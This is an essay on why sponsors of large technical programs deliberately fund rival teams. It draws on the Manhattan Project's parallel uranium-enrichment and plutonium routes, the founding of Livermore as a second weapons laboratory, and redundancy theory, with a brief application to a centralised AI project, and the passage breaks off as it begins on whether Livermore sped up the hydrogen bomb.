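# Rival teams and duplicated work inside a single large technical program

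## What does it mean for one program to compete with itself?

Large technical programs normally divide their work so that each team does a different job, and a manager who finds two teams on the same job will usually merge them. A few sponsors have deliberately paid for the same job twice. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, developed two bomb designs side by side. In 1952 the United States government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with its existing one at Los Alamos in New Mexico. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, on a single collider.

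Each of these sponsors controlled the whole program and could have put all its money and its best people into one team. In competition between companies, no single body decides how many will try to sell the same thing. But a sponsor that sets up a rival to its own team has judged a second team to be worth more than a bigger first one. The general term for this is internal rivalry, in which two or more teams under one sponsor have the same or overlapping goals and compete for credit or funding.

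### Four ways to pay for the same job twice

Parallel routes are different technical methods that a sponsor pursues at the same time to reach one goal, because nobody knows which will work. The Manhattan Project's two bomb designs are an example. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that the project carried both designs from the production of fissile material through to the finished weapon. Congress ordered the study to examine how the American weapons laboratories, which the federal agency NNSA runs, compete and check their work. Parallel routes can end once one of them succeeds.

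Rival laboratories are more permanent. Each has its own staff, habits and budget to defend, and they keep competing for one assignment after another. Livermore's charter required it to work on designs different from those at Los Alamos, and the National Academies credit this difference with producing a distinct technical culture at Livermore.

In independent replication, a second team answers the same question as the first with its own equipment, methods and staff. Unlike parallel routes, replication requires the two answers to be comparable. The practice is common in particle physics. Grannis and Montgomery (2023), in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, list the colliders built since about 1980 and find two or more general-purpose experiments at nearly all of them, even though individual detectors had become expensive. Both physicists worked on DØ, the second detector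 at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, so they have first-hand knowledge of the practice but also a reason to defend it.

Inter-laboratory peer review is the formal examination of one laboratory's work by a second laboratory able to do that work itself. The National Academies distinguish such peers from JASON, a group of outside scientists who often advise the American government on defence. JASON's members may be excellent physicists, but they could not have designed a warhead under review. Only another warhead laboratory could have, so a sponsor can get this kind of review only if it has already paid for a second laboratory.

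### Spare parts, markets and quality control

Spare parts are one of several familiar arrangements that look like these but work differently. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, point to the three inertial navigation systems aboard a Boeing 747. All three do the same job, but nobody's budget depends on which performs best, and nobody installed the third to find a better way to navigate. A spare protects against a component breaking down, but if it has the same design as the original, it doesn't protect against a flaw in that design.

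Competition counts as internal to a program when the sponsor creates it and can stop it, even if the rival teams work for private companies. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran, 2011) notes that Congress authorised two manufacturers to produce engines for the F-35 fighter, and that the House of Representatives voted in early 2011 to end the funding for one of them. A market of separate firms also produces rivals with different ideas, but no sponsor arranges them. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022), a blog post on military procurement, gives the example of rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and according to the post, it would never have known that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not decided to build its own rocket.

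Ordinary quality control takes place inside one organisation. Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, makes the non-nuclear parts of warheads and has an Independent Surety Assessment team to examine them. The team's members report to the laboratory's director and work outside the units they assess, but all of them are Sandia employees on assignments of up to three years. They may well find errors, but they cannot supply a second institution's methods and assumptions. Most large programs have plenty of this kind of checking. The National Academies estimate that each weapons laboratory takes part in some 800 weapons-related reviews a year, and that about half of those involve nobody from outside the laboratory.

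Duplication can also arise without anyone choosing it. Doran cites a federal audit that counted 82 American programs to ensure teacher quality. He attributes such duplication to congressional committees whose territories overlap and which each gain from having their own programs. On his account, Congress did not weigh the merits of duplication and decide in favour of it. We can therefore learn little from these cases about what a sponsor gains by planning duplication.

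### Insurance, better designs and the detection of mistakes

A sponsor might want a second team to insure against a route failing, to get better designs through competition, or to catch mistakes. People who defend duplication often switch between these reasons, but each depends on a different calculation.

The simplest reason for a program to compete with itself is insurance. Suppose a technical route has a 40% chance of failing. If a second route has the same chance and the two fail for unrelated reasons, both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A third such route lowers the chance of total failure to 6.4%, while the cost only doubles or triples. The teams don't need to talk to each other or even produce similar things, because the sponsor needs only one success and the ability to recognise it.

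Competition helps a program in two ways. First, the sponsor has more than one design to choose from. If the quality of each team's design were a random score, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, one team would average 50, the better of two about 67, and the best of three 75, even if no one worked harder. Second, a team adds effort or imagination because it has a rival. Either way, the sponsor has to pick the right design at the downselect, when it chooses one competing design or team to continue.

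Rival teams detect errors by comparing their answers. Suppose two teams each answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, again for unrelated reasons. Both are right in 81% of cases, exactly one is wrong in 18%, and both are wrong in 1%. The second team is worth paying for because of the 18%, where a sponsor with only one team would have had no rival answer to warn it. The disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake, but finding out who takes more work, a third team, or a test that settles the matter. The 1% is also a best case. Common-cause failure, in which one fault or false assumption defeats several supposedly separate checks at once, can push it towards 10%, and at 10% the second team detects nothing.

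The value of rival teams depends heavily on whether the program has a decisive test, meaning a trial whose result shows who was right without anyone's judgement. A full-scale nuclear explosion is the standard example. The National Academies call it "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design, and report that results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. With such a test, the sponsor can tell which route worked and which design is better, and can learn of many mistakes without a rival to point them out. But nuclear tests generally covered the nuclear explosive package rather than the rest of the warhead, and a failed test did not by itself explain the failure, so the laboratories shared the results of failed tests to work out the cause.

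Evidence for one benefit is therefore not evidence for another. If a program starts two routes and one fails, the other has proved useful as insurance. This does not show whether either team would have noticed an error in the other's calculations, because the teams may never have looked. A run of excellent designs is good evidence for competition, but many mistakes may still have gone undetected. Similarly, a reviewer who finds errors all year may never prompt a new idea.

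Los Alamos and Livermore, two American weapons laboratories, mainly provided one of these benefits while nuclear testing continued and another after it ended. During the Cold War, they held more than 50 formal design competitions. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they later did, largely because nuclear tests showed whether a design worked. The United States stopped testing in 1992. By 2015 the National Academies judged peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust" and design competition "not robust". There had been no full competition for a nuclear package since the tests ended. The National Academies' study treats the two activities as separate, stating that "design competition is not a type of peer review."

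### The case for duplication, and the doctrine it opposed

The scholarly defence of duplication goes back to Martin Landau, a political scientist then at the City University of New York, whose article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* appeared in *Public Administration Review* in 1969. The article opens with Landau's plane making an emergency landing with a faulty rudder. The pilot told him afterwards that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and asked why people who design government agencies aim for the opposite.

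Landau argued that an organisation without overlap works only if every unit in it is perfectly reliable. He was answering the belief that in a well-run administration each function belongs to one unit, the units fit together precisely, and any duplication is waste. Acquisition Talk's post gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. If every step must work, the whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Landau took his remedy from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that enough redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. The chance of failure falls exponentially as duplicates are added, so the extra cost may be manageable.

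Apart from his point about unreliable parts, Landau argues in the article that any plan, once in operation, is an experiment, and that an experiment without controls cannot show which course of action is best. He therefore wanted agencies to run several competing strategies "both simultaneously and separately". Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that, in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected."

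Von Neumann's result supports duplication as insurance when parts break down independently, while the argument from controls supports it as a means of detection, which requires someone to compare the results. Neither shows that rivalry makes people design better things. Landau's later paper with Donald Chisholm has a similar gap. They call efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration", and one of their examples is Chrysler, which eliminated its parts inventory and then, during a strike, had to idle 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. The example is a fair warning about keeping too little in reserve, but Chrysler lacked spare parts, and a rival team would not have supplied them.

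The efficiency argument that Landau opposed has substance, and according to Doran it was still the dominant academic position in 2011. The cost of a second team is certain, while the benefit depends on a failure that may never happen. Overlapping programs also need expensive coordination, and when they are poorly coordinated they can undermine their shared goal. The economist Milton Friedman argued on such grounds for replacing America's many anti-poverty programs with cash grants. Defenders of duplication sometimes overstate how far officials followed this doctrine. Acquisition Talk's 2022 post blames the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in the 1960s for eliminating duplicate weapons projects, but a reader commented that McNamara had also given the country the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, an extremely expensive form of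 redundancy.

Landau's article was almost entirely theoretical. Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, applied the argument to actual agencies in *Parallel Systems* (1985), which grew out of his study of public transport in three American cities. The earlier version of that study, a volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, set out two separate hypotheses: that rival planners would search harder for alternatives, and that overlapping services would be more reliable.

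Transit in the San Francisco Bay Area provides evidence that duplication can act as insurance. A bus agency and a rail district ran overlapping services there. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical trouble and labour disputes, but the organisations were almost completely independent, so a failure in one did not impair the other. The combined system proved more reliable than either part. An earthquake in 1989 tested the overlapping routes much more harshly by putting the Bay Bridge out of use. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* recounts that many commuters then crossed by the underwater rail tunnel, which had a great deal of spare capacity.

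The study's evidence on competition came from Minneapolis–St. Paul, where two regional agencies put forward rival transit plans. Their dispute drew public attention to the basic choices, gave the state legislature time to think, and led to a system that no participant had envisaged at the start. It also became too personal, and the study suggested formal rules of procedure to contain that.

In Washington, a single agency ran both buses and trains, and it performed more reliably than Bendor had expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative technical design. That design provided some of the reliability that duplication was supposed to provide. However, managers focused on finishing the rail system and neglected the buses for years. Cutting bus routes parallel to the railway saved several million dollars a year, but there was no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved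 money.

Three cities that differ in many other ways cannot settle a general question, and none of the three findings concerns one agency catching another's technical errors. Bendor concluded only that people had placed far more confidence in monopoly than the evidence warranted. Scholars of public management still disagree about redundancy. *Redundancy as a strategy in disaster response systems*, which examines three large wildfires, starts from the observation that existing theories contradict one another on whether redundancy makes a system more or less resilient.

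The same question arises with proposals for a centralised AI project, a single organisation that would do all frontier AI development for a country or group of countries. Merging the companies that now build these systems separately would end whatever checking they do on one another. A government that merged them would have to choose between one large team and two rivals, as the sponsors of the bomb and the collider did. Its choice should depend on which of the three benefits it hoped to keep.

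## Why did the Manhattan Project pursue several routes to the same bomb?

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of parallel routes. In 1942 its leaders decided, as insurance, to develop several ways of producing the material for an atomic bomb, because they had seen none of them work on an industrial scale and feared that Germany was ahead. By the summer of 1944 nearly every route was in trouble, and the project recovered partly by combining some of them.

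### The shortage of bomb material

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep the process going. Uranium-235 does this, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two because they are forms of the same element. Their atoms differ in mass by little more than 1%, and a separation plant has to exploit that small difference repeatedly. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official US Department of Energy history, reports that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

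Researchers worked on four main methods of separating, or enriching, uranium. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley worked on the electromagnetic method, in which a magnet bends the paths of charged uranium atoms, and those of the lighter atoms bend more. A group at Columbia University worked on gaseous diffusion, which relies on lighter molecules passing slightly more easily through a porous barrier. The centrifuge, developed mainly at the University of Virginia, separates uranium gas by spinning it, much as a cream separator does with milk. In thermal diffusion, which Philip Abelson studied at the Carnegie Institution and then for the US Navy, the lighter form drifts towards the hot wall of a column and the heavier form towards the cold one.

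The fifth route avoided enrichment. Inside a nuclear reactor, which scientists then called a pile, some of the plentiful uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, it can be extracted chemically. But in the summer of 1942 nobody had run a reactor. Glenn Seaborg's team in Chicago isolated its first microscopic sample of pure plutonium only that August. To be useful, the extraction process would have to work at roughly a billion times the laboratory scale.

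Nobody knew how much material a bomb would take. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), a management study of the project, quotes the recollections of General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge in September 1942. When Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was, he expected an answer of 25% or 50%, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. The estimate roughly doubled during 1942, and in July 1943 the project turned out to need three times more material than expected. Each increase made every route less likely to deliver in time, so the routes' chances of failure were never wholly independent.

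### Choosing without a front-runner

Experts had already tried to pick the best method. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible and recommended gaseous diffusion on a massive scale. It dismissed plutonium and the other three enrichment methods. Plutonium and two of those methods later contributed to the bombs dropped on Japan, while gaseous diffusion came close to failing.

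The Americans declined to make such a choice. In the spring of 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, that five methods looked equally promising. He expected unforeseen delays to separate them by six months or a year, and warned that discarding some of them now might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". On 23 May a committee of the scientific leaders recommended taking four methods to the pilot-plant stage and to full production planning: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, the electromagnetic method and plutonium. Gosling says the committee chose this course because it could not identify a front-runner. The list did not include thermal diffusion, which an earlier government committee had looked at briefly in 1940 and decided was not worth pursuing.

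Groves agreed with Conant. In October 1942 he said that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. But he also wanted decisions by the end of the year, and on 12 November the project's governing committee cancelled the centrifuge. Westinghouse could not stop parts of its model centrifuge, which it was still building, from failing under severe vibration. The other three methods were to go straight to full-scale plants.

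Dropping the centrifuge was sensible on the evidence of 1942, but it turned out to be the best method. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made it work after the war, and that it became about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. He judges that it could have worked during the war too, and that the American and Soviet teams committed too early to one basic design. Having other routes protected the Manhattan Project from the centrifuge's failure but did not prompt anyone to ask whether it had failed for a good reason.

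Expert opinion on the remaining methods kept shifting. That autumn the scientists' executive committee considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, until Conant talked it out of this. Within weeks a review committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked gaseous diffusion first. The Lewis committee doubted that Lawrence could ever make enough uranium-235 for military use, and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. Conant disagreed, and they compromised. On 28 December President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, along with the compromise electromagnetic plant. Lawrence's method later carried out the final stage of enrichment for the uranium bomb, so the program would have been in serious difficulty if it had built only the Lewis committee's first choice.

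### Joining the enrichment plants together

The project began building the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in February 1943. Its first production unit ran so badly that Groves shut it down in December, and the second did little better. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, had a more basic problem, because nobody could manufacture a satisfactory barrier. In late summer 1943 the project gave up on making fully enriched uranium at K-25 and decided that the plant would supply Y-12 with partly enriched uranium instead. By the middle of 1944 even the British had lost faith in gaseous diffusion.

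The most helpful idea came from outside the project. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb effort, but Abelson had continued his thermal diffusion work for the Navy, mainly with submarines in mind. In the spring of 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that Abelson's method might be useful for the first small step of enrichment. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, into operation at Oak Ridge. S-50 had 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant, and used steam from the power station already built for K-25.

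The project's engineers now had three methods of enriching uranium, and they experimented with the order in which to use them. By April 1945 they had settled on passing uranium from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12. Ord explains that each process worked best at a different level of enrichment, so chaining them made the whole much more efficient.

Ord also gives each plant's share of the total cost, taken from Hewlett and Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Gosling puts the cost of K-25 at $500 million. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, at about $390 million up to the end of 1945. Hanford accounted for a fifth of the total cost, so the total must have been just under $2 billion. The costs below for Y-12 and S-50 are estimates based on that total.

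| Plant | Route | Share of total cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | 26% | $500 million |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | 24% | $470 million (estimated) |
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | 1% | $10–30 million (estimated) |
| Hanford | Plutonium | 20% | $390 million |

Historians give other totals because they count different things. Gosling gives about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, and Ord gives $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945. Los Alamos, where scientists worked on more than one bomb design, took only 4% of the spending, so a second design cost far less than a second factory.

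### The end of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos began in 1943 with two main designs. The gun design adapted familiar artillery, and the laboratory expected it to work with either uranium or plutonium. It put most of its early effort into the plutonium version because a working plutonium gun would need only minor changes to use uranium. The other design, implosion, used explosives to compress the material. Nobody had built anything like it, and a small group under Seth Neddermeyer worked on it as a second priority. Interest in implosion grew in late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested how the laboratory might make it faster and more effective.

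The first plutonium samples came from a particle accelerator at Berkeley. In April 1944 Los Alamos received the first samples made in a reactor, from the experimental pile at Oak Ridge. Atoms in the reactor samples split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in the accelerator sample. The cause was a heavier isotope, which Seaborg had warned would form when plutonium was left in a reactor. In a gun-type bomb, this plutonium would start to react too early and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory kept measuring until July and got the same result. On 17 July 1944 the project stopped work on the gun-type plutonium bomb.

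Lenfle describes the position as a dead end on both sides, because the project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and too little uranium-235 for the gun design, which was workable. Within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He could do so because the gun was by then an engineering job that needed fewer scientists, and because Neddermeyer's group and its successors had already learned a good deal about implosion. The measurements were new and might have been misinterpreted, so he told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart the abandoned work without losing more than a month.

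The project had originally created the plutonium program as a backup for uranium, but by then the roles had reversed because implosion looked unlikely to work. On 7 August Groves gave the Army Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, a new timetable. Implosion weapons might be ready in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. Groves was more confident of a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, with one or two more by the end of that year.

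So the uranium route offered a good chance of one bomb by a certain date, but very few after it. Ord reckons that the uranium process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and produced fewer bombs. By the end of 1945, according to Popp and colleagues, Oak Ridge had made enough uranium for three or four weapons, while Hanford could supply plutonium for a new one about every ten days. The project successfully tested a plutonium implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and used a second plutonium bomb against Nagasaki on 9 August. If the uranium route had failed completely, the United States would still have had an atomic bomb that summer. But nobody could have known this in July 1944, and the value of keeping the uranium route as insurance depended on what the project knew then.

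Ord suggests that if scientists had understood the plutonium problem from the beginning, they might have judged implosion too difficult and abandoned plutonium, which became the more productive route. This is only a guess, but it fits Conant's argument. A program that picks a winner on early evidence will sometimes drop a route because of a difficulty it could have solved.

### When is it worth paying for several routes at once?

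Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the economic theory of parallel development in the 1950s. They thought the Air Force tried to specify new weapons in full before anyone knew what would work. One of them, Richard Nelson, made the case for parallel efforts in a 1959 paper, using the atomic bomb as his example, and published a fuller treatment in 1961. As Lenfle summarises the 1959 paper, early estimates of cost and performance are unreliable, but the early stages of development are relatively cheap, so a sponsor should start several efforts and drop some as the estimates improve. Nelson thought this suited cases where scientists knew too little to choose confidently and there was no time to try the alternatives one after another. When there was time, he preferred more background research before any development began.

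A simple example shows why time matters. Suppose a sponsor has three independent routes, each of which costs *c*, takes one period and has a 40% chance of success. All three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, so the chance of at least one success is 0.784, whether the sponsor runs the routes together or in turn.

Running all three routes together costs 3*c* and takes one period. If the sponsor runs them in turn, it always pays for the first, pays for the second only if the first fails (60% of the time), and pays for the third only if the first two both fail (36% of the time). The average cost is therefore (1 + 0.6 + 0.36)*c*, or 1.96*c*, and the work takes 1.96 periods on average. Running the routes together costs an extra 1.04*c* and saves 0.96 of a period on average. If a period's delay costs *d*, the sponsor should run all three together when 0.96*d* is greater than 1.04*c*,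 which means when *d* is more than about 1.08*c*, or slightly more than the cost of one route.

The Manhattan Project's leaders had good reason to think they were far above this threshold. Ord calculates that the entire program cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. If the bomb would end the war, a month's delay would cost more than three times as much as all the routes combined, before counting lives or the danger that Germany might get a bomb first. The leaders did not know that the bomb would end the war, but it didn't have to be very likely for the expected cost of a delay to exceed the cost of the routes.

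The example also shows why a sponsor should eventually stop adding routes. The first route provides a 40% chance of success, the second adds 24 percentage points, the third adds 14.4, and a fourth would add only 8.6 for the same price. RAND's researchers likewise found that the benefit of adding routes fell quickly after three or four.

Nelson's own proposal was to study every route first and then finish only one that worked, which was cheaper than completing them all. Suppose that a tenth of the money were enough to reveal whether a route would work. The sponsor could then study all three for 0.3*c* and spend a further 0.9*c* on finishing one of the successes, if there were any. The average cost would be about 1.01*c*, a third of the cost of completing all three, with the same 0.784 chance of success. The implosion group at Los Alamos was close to this model, since it began as a small effort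 that the laboratory could expand when it had to. The enrichment plants were far from it, because Groves had skipped the pilot plants to save time and 89% of the money for K-25 went into building it. By the time anyone knew how well K-25 worked, the project had already spent most of the money that cancelling the plant could have saved.

### Routes that added up

The calculation assumes that each route either succeeds completely or fails. Lenfle argues that most of the literature since Nelson has made the same assumption and has therefore missed what happened in 1944. None of the enrichment methods was working as its designers had promised. The project's leaders moved people from one route to another, brought in a method they had earlier rejected, and combined methods that had been competitors. On this reading, a sponsor who keeps several routes going gets more than several chances of complete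 success, because two routes that partly fail may succeed in combination. The figure of 0.784 does not include that possibility.

Lenfle's chronology is a little too simple. He describes a pure race until mid-1944 and then a switch to combining the methods, but Gosling dates the decision to make K-25 feed Y-12 to late summer 1943 and says it fitted a strategy Groves had already adopted. The leaders seem to have moved toward combining the methods gradually, as one plant after another fell short. This doesn't affect the main point, which depends on what the plants eventually did.

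The project could combine its three enrichment methods because each took in uranium and raised its share of uranium-235, so the output of one could feed the next with few changes to either. Lenfle doubts that a sponsor could do the same with routes whose parts depend closely on one another. The project had no comparable way to link its uranium and plutonium routes, and it ran both to the end. Lenfle also stresses that someone had to be able to see every route and move resources between them. Groves and Oppenheimer could do this with the full support of the government, but rival companies would have found it much harder.

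Central control also had a weakness that Lenfle does not emphasize. A single sponsor can run several routes at once, but it also decides which ones to leave out. The project's leaders could add thermal diffusion in 1944 only because Abelson had another sponsor. The Uranium Committee had turned his method down in 1940, and Bush and Conant passed over it in 1942 because they thought it would take too long. If the Manhattan Project had controlled all American nuclear research, it might have had no working thermal diffusion method to take up.

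The Manhattan Project is only one case, and Nelson and Lenfle both chose it because it succeeded. It had almost unlimited money and many of the world's best physicists. Lenfle says that wartime conditions do not limit his findings, since they gave the managers freedom to try many strategies. But those conditions make it hard to say whether a poorer program with the same strategy would have finished any of its routes.

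### Germany and graphite

The German nuclear program shows what can happen when one mistaken measurement closes off a route. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons. The two main candidates were graphite and heavy water. Graphite was much easier to obtain, although it had to be exceptionally pure. Heavy water was scarce, and the world's main source was a single plant in Norway.

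Ord recounts that both British and German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples contained impurities, and ruled it out. The Americans later told the British about the error. Nobody told the Germans, who relied on heavy water from the Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord calls graphite "a surprisingly important stumbling block", since the right answer was not especially hard to find, but a team that had already recorded the wrong one had little reason to check again. Having heavy water as an alternative may even have made this worse, because the mistake about graphite never stopped the German scientists' work.

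The Americans chose graphite early, but they also built plants to make heavy water in case a later reactor needed it. These plants took about 1% of the project's budget.

The importance of the graphite decision depends on what the Germans were trying to do, and historians disagree about that. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, accepts that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required. But he argues that in another sense the scientists did try to build one, because they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reject this, arguing that the German project was only ever a scientific study of nuclear energy, that nobody asked its members for a plan for a bomb, and that those members never understood how one would work. Two of the three have been arguing against Walker since 2015, so they are parties to the dispute.

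The graphite error was real and probably set German work back, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of a German bomb. If Popp and colleagues are right, better graphite measurements would probably have given Germany a working reactor sooner, but not a bomb. If Walker is right, the error set the scientists back further, but it still cannot explain why their government spent so little. Popp and colleagues estimate that Y-12's electricity bill alone was about as large as the whole German nuclear budget. Ord's own account suggests that graphite was only part of the trouble. German teams used an inefficient reactor layout for most of the war, and after they changed it in February 1945 they came close to a self-sustaining reaction with heavy water.

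### Insurance without cross-checking

The Manhattan Project's routes competed for money and priority, and Gosling describes keen competition among the laboratories before the meetings of November 1942. But the laboratories had no duty to check one another's work and little opportunity to do so. The Columbia group was trying to find out whether a barrier would work, while Lawrence was testing his magnets at Berkeley, so a success at Berkeley could not reveal a mistake at Columbia.

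The plutonium problem, the project's most serious technical surprise, is the clearest example. Los Alamos found it while working on the threatened plutonium route, by measuring plutonium from the pilot reactor. The uranium teams played no part in the discovery, but their route meant that the project could survive it.

The plutonium route included something closer to a check. DuPont, the chemical company that built the Hanford reactors, compared its own reactor design with one from the Chicago scientists and adopted theirs. It also insisted on adding many extra tubes for uranium, over the objections of some of the scientists, who thought this overcautious. In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor started up and then shut itself down, at first for no known reason. A by-product of the reaction was absorbing its neutrons, and the operators overcame the effect by filling the extra tubes. DuPont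 had not predicted this fault, so the tubes were a generous safety margin, added by a company whose engineering habits differed from the scientists'.

The best examples of one team correcting another's physics came from exchanges between Britain and the United States. According to Ord, American scientists spent two years considering a type of uranium bomb that could only have fizzled, until the British pointed out the problem. The Americans then corrected the British about graphite. In 1941 Bush asked an American committee to work out how much uranium a bomb would need, partly to check the British figure. In each case, two groups had worked on the same question and were willing to compare answers.

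## Why was Livermore founded, and what did competition produce?

The Manhattan Project pursued rival routes to a bomb only until it had one. After the war, Los Alamos was the only American laboratory designing nuclear explosives until September 1952, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons program, opened a second one at Livermore. The AEC's decision was less deliberate than the usual explanation, that the government wanted competition, suggests. The new laboratory also did its best work on something other than what its supporters had intended.

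### The campaign for a second laboratory

The dispute began with the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse and can be far more powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb. Edward Teller had worked on the idea at Los Alamos during the war. Afterwards Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, asked him to stay and lead the laboratory's theoretical work. By Bradbury's account, Teller refused because Bradbury would not agree either to test 12 fission weapons a year or to abandon them for the hydrogen bomb. *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018), a study written for Los Alamos, reproduces Bradbury's side of the quarrel at length.

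When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller called for a hydrogen bomb immediately. President Truman ordered the AEC to pursue one in January 1950. According to Washington Monthly, Teller had become convinced that Los Alamos under Bradbury was not dedicated enough to the project. By 1951 he and his allies in the Air Force wanted a separate laboratory that would put the hydrogen bomb first. The National Academies give two further reasons for a second laboratory: skilled people do better work when equally skilled rivals challenge them, and a second group of designers reduces the risk that everyone shares the same blind spots.

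The leading opponents of a second laboratory were Oppenheimer, who chaired the AEC's main committee of scientific advisers, and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman. In the traditional account, the AEC cared more about improving fission weapons and wanted above all to protect Los Alamos. By Bradbury's count, Los Alamos employed only 8 theoreticians in 1946 and 35 in 1950, and a second laboratory might have recruited from the same small group.

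### An old air base and a team from Berkeley

Barton Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, argues that the traditional account is partisan and incomplete but not wrong. Hacker was Livermore's historian, which gave him access to its files but also a stake in the subject. He traces the laboratory to two earlier projects, both unrelated to competition.

Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory had developed electromagnetic separation during the war, proposed a giant particle accelerator to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that he expected hydrogen bombs to need. The machine could also turn waste uranium into plutonium, which was attractive because most known uranium deposits were abroad. The AEC approved a full-size model of the front end little more than a week after Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The model was a vacuum chamber 60 feet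 long and 60 feet across, too big for Berkeley, so the AEC put it on a disused naval air station at Livermore, 40 miles away. The model never ran without trouble. Prospectors then found plenty of uranium in the American West, and the AEC ended the program in August 1952. By then it owned a large site with usable buildings.

The second project supplied the people. Herbert York, a Berkeley physicist who had finished his doctorate in 1949, heard that Los Alamos was short of staff for its hydrogen bomb work. In early 1950 he and his colleague Hugh Bradner committed Berkeley to measuring the temperature of burning fusion fuel in a test code-named George. Their team of 54 prepared the equipment at Livermore. The explosion, in May 1951, destroyed the detectors in a fraction of a second, but buried cable had already carried the data to a recording station. The experiment was a complete success, and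 most of the team went back to ordinary research.

Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, asked Lawrence in December 1951 about opening a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence liked the idea and sent York to ask Teller and the other supporters what they thought. Teller had more ambitious plans but did not object. The AEC could now enlarge an existing laboratory on a site it already owned, instead of creating a new institution in an unknown place. Oppenheimer and Dean both testified later that this had helped to change their minds. Dean spoke of "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows" who could staff the laboratory. Cost and the shortage of scientists had probably been serious objections, since Lawrence's proposal largely met both.

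York planned cautiously. His first formal plan assumed a staff of as few as 81, who would mainly make measurements for Los Alamos but also contribute to "longer range development of new ideas". In May 1952 the commissioners decided to ask the University of California to test instruments and components for the hydrogen bomb program. When Livermore opened that September, it had 123 people, about 50 of them still at Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000. By comparison, Los Alamos had about 3,000 employees in 1954.

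This history is hard to reconcile with the account both laboratories now give. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article published by Los Alamos, quotes a Livermore program director who says the government explicitly founded his laboratory to provide competition. The National Academies likewise describe a charter to pursue deliberately different designs. But Hacker found that neither the university nor the AEC paid much attention to formal mission statements, and that Livermore's first role was to support Los Alamos. He acknowledges the political pressure, which he says the AEC could no longer resist by early 1952. Teller and the Air Force wanted a rival to Los Alamos, but the AEC gave them a small support group, which later grew into a rival.

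### Did the rival speed up the hydrogen bomb?

Teller's main argument for a second laboratory was that it would produce a hydrogen bomb sooner. The dates do not support the claim that Livermore did so.

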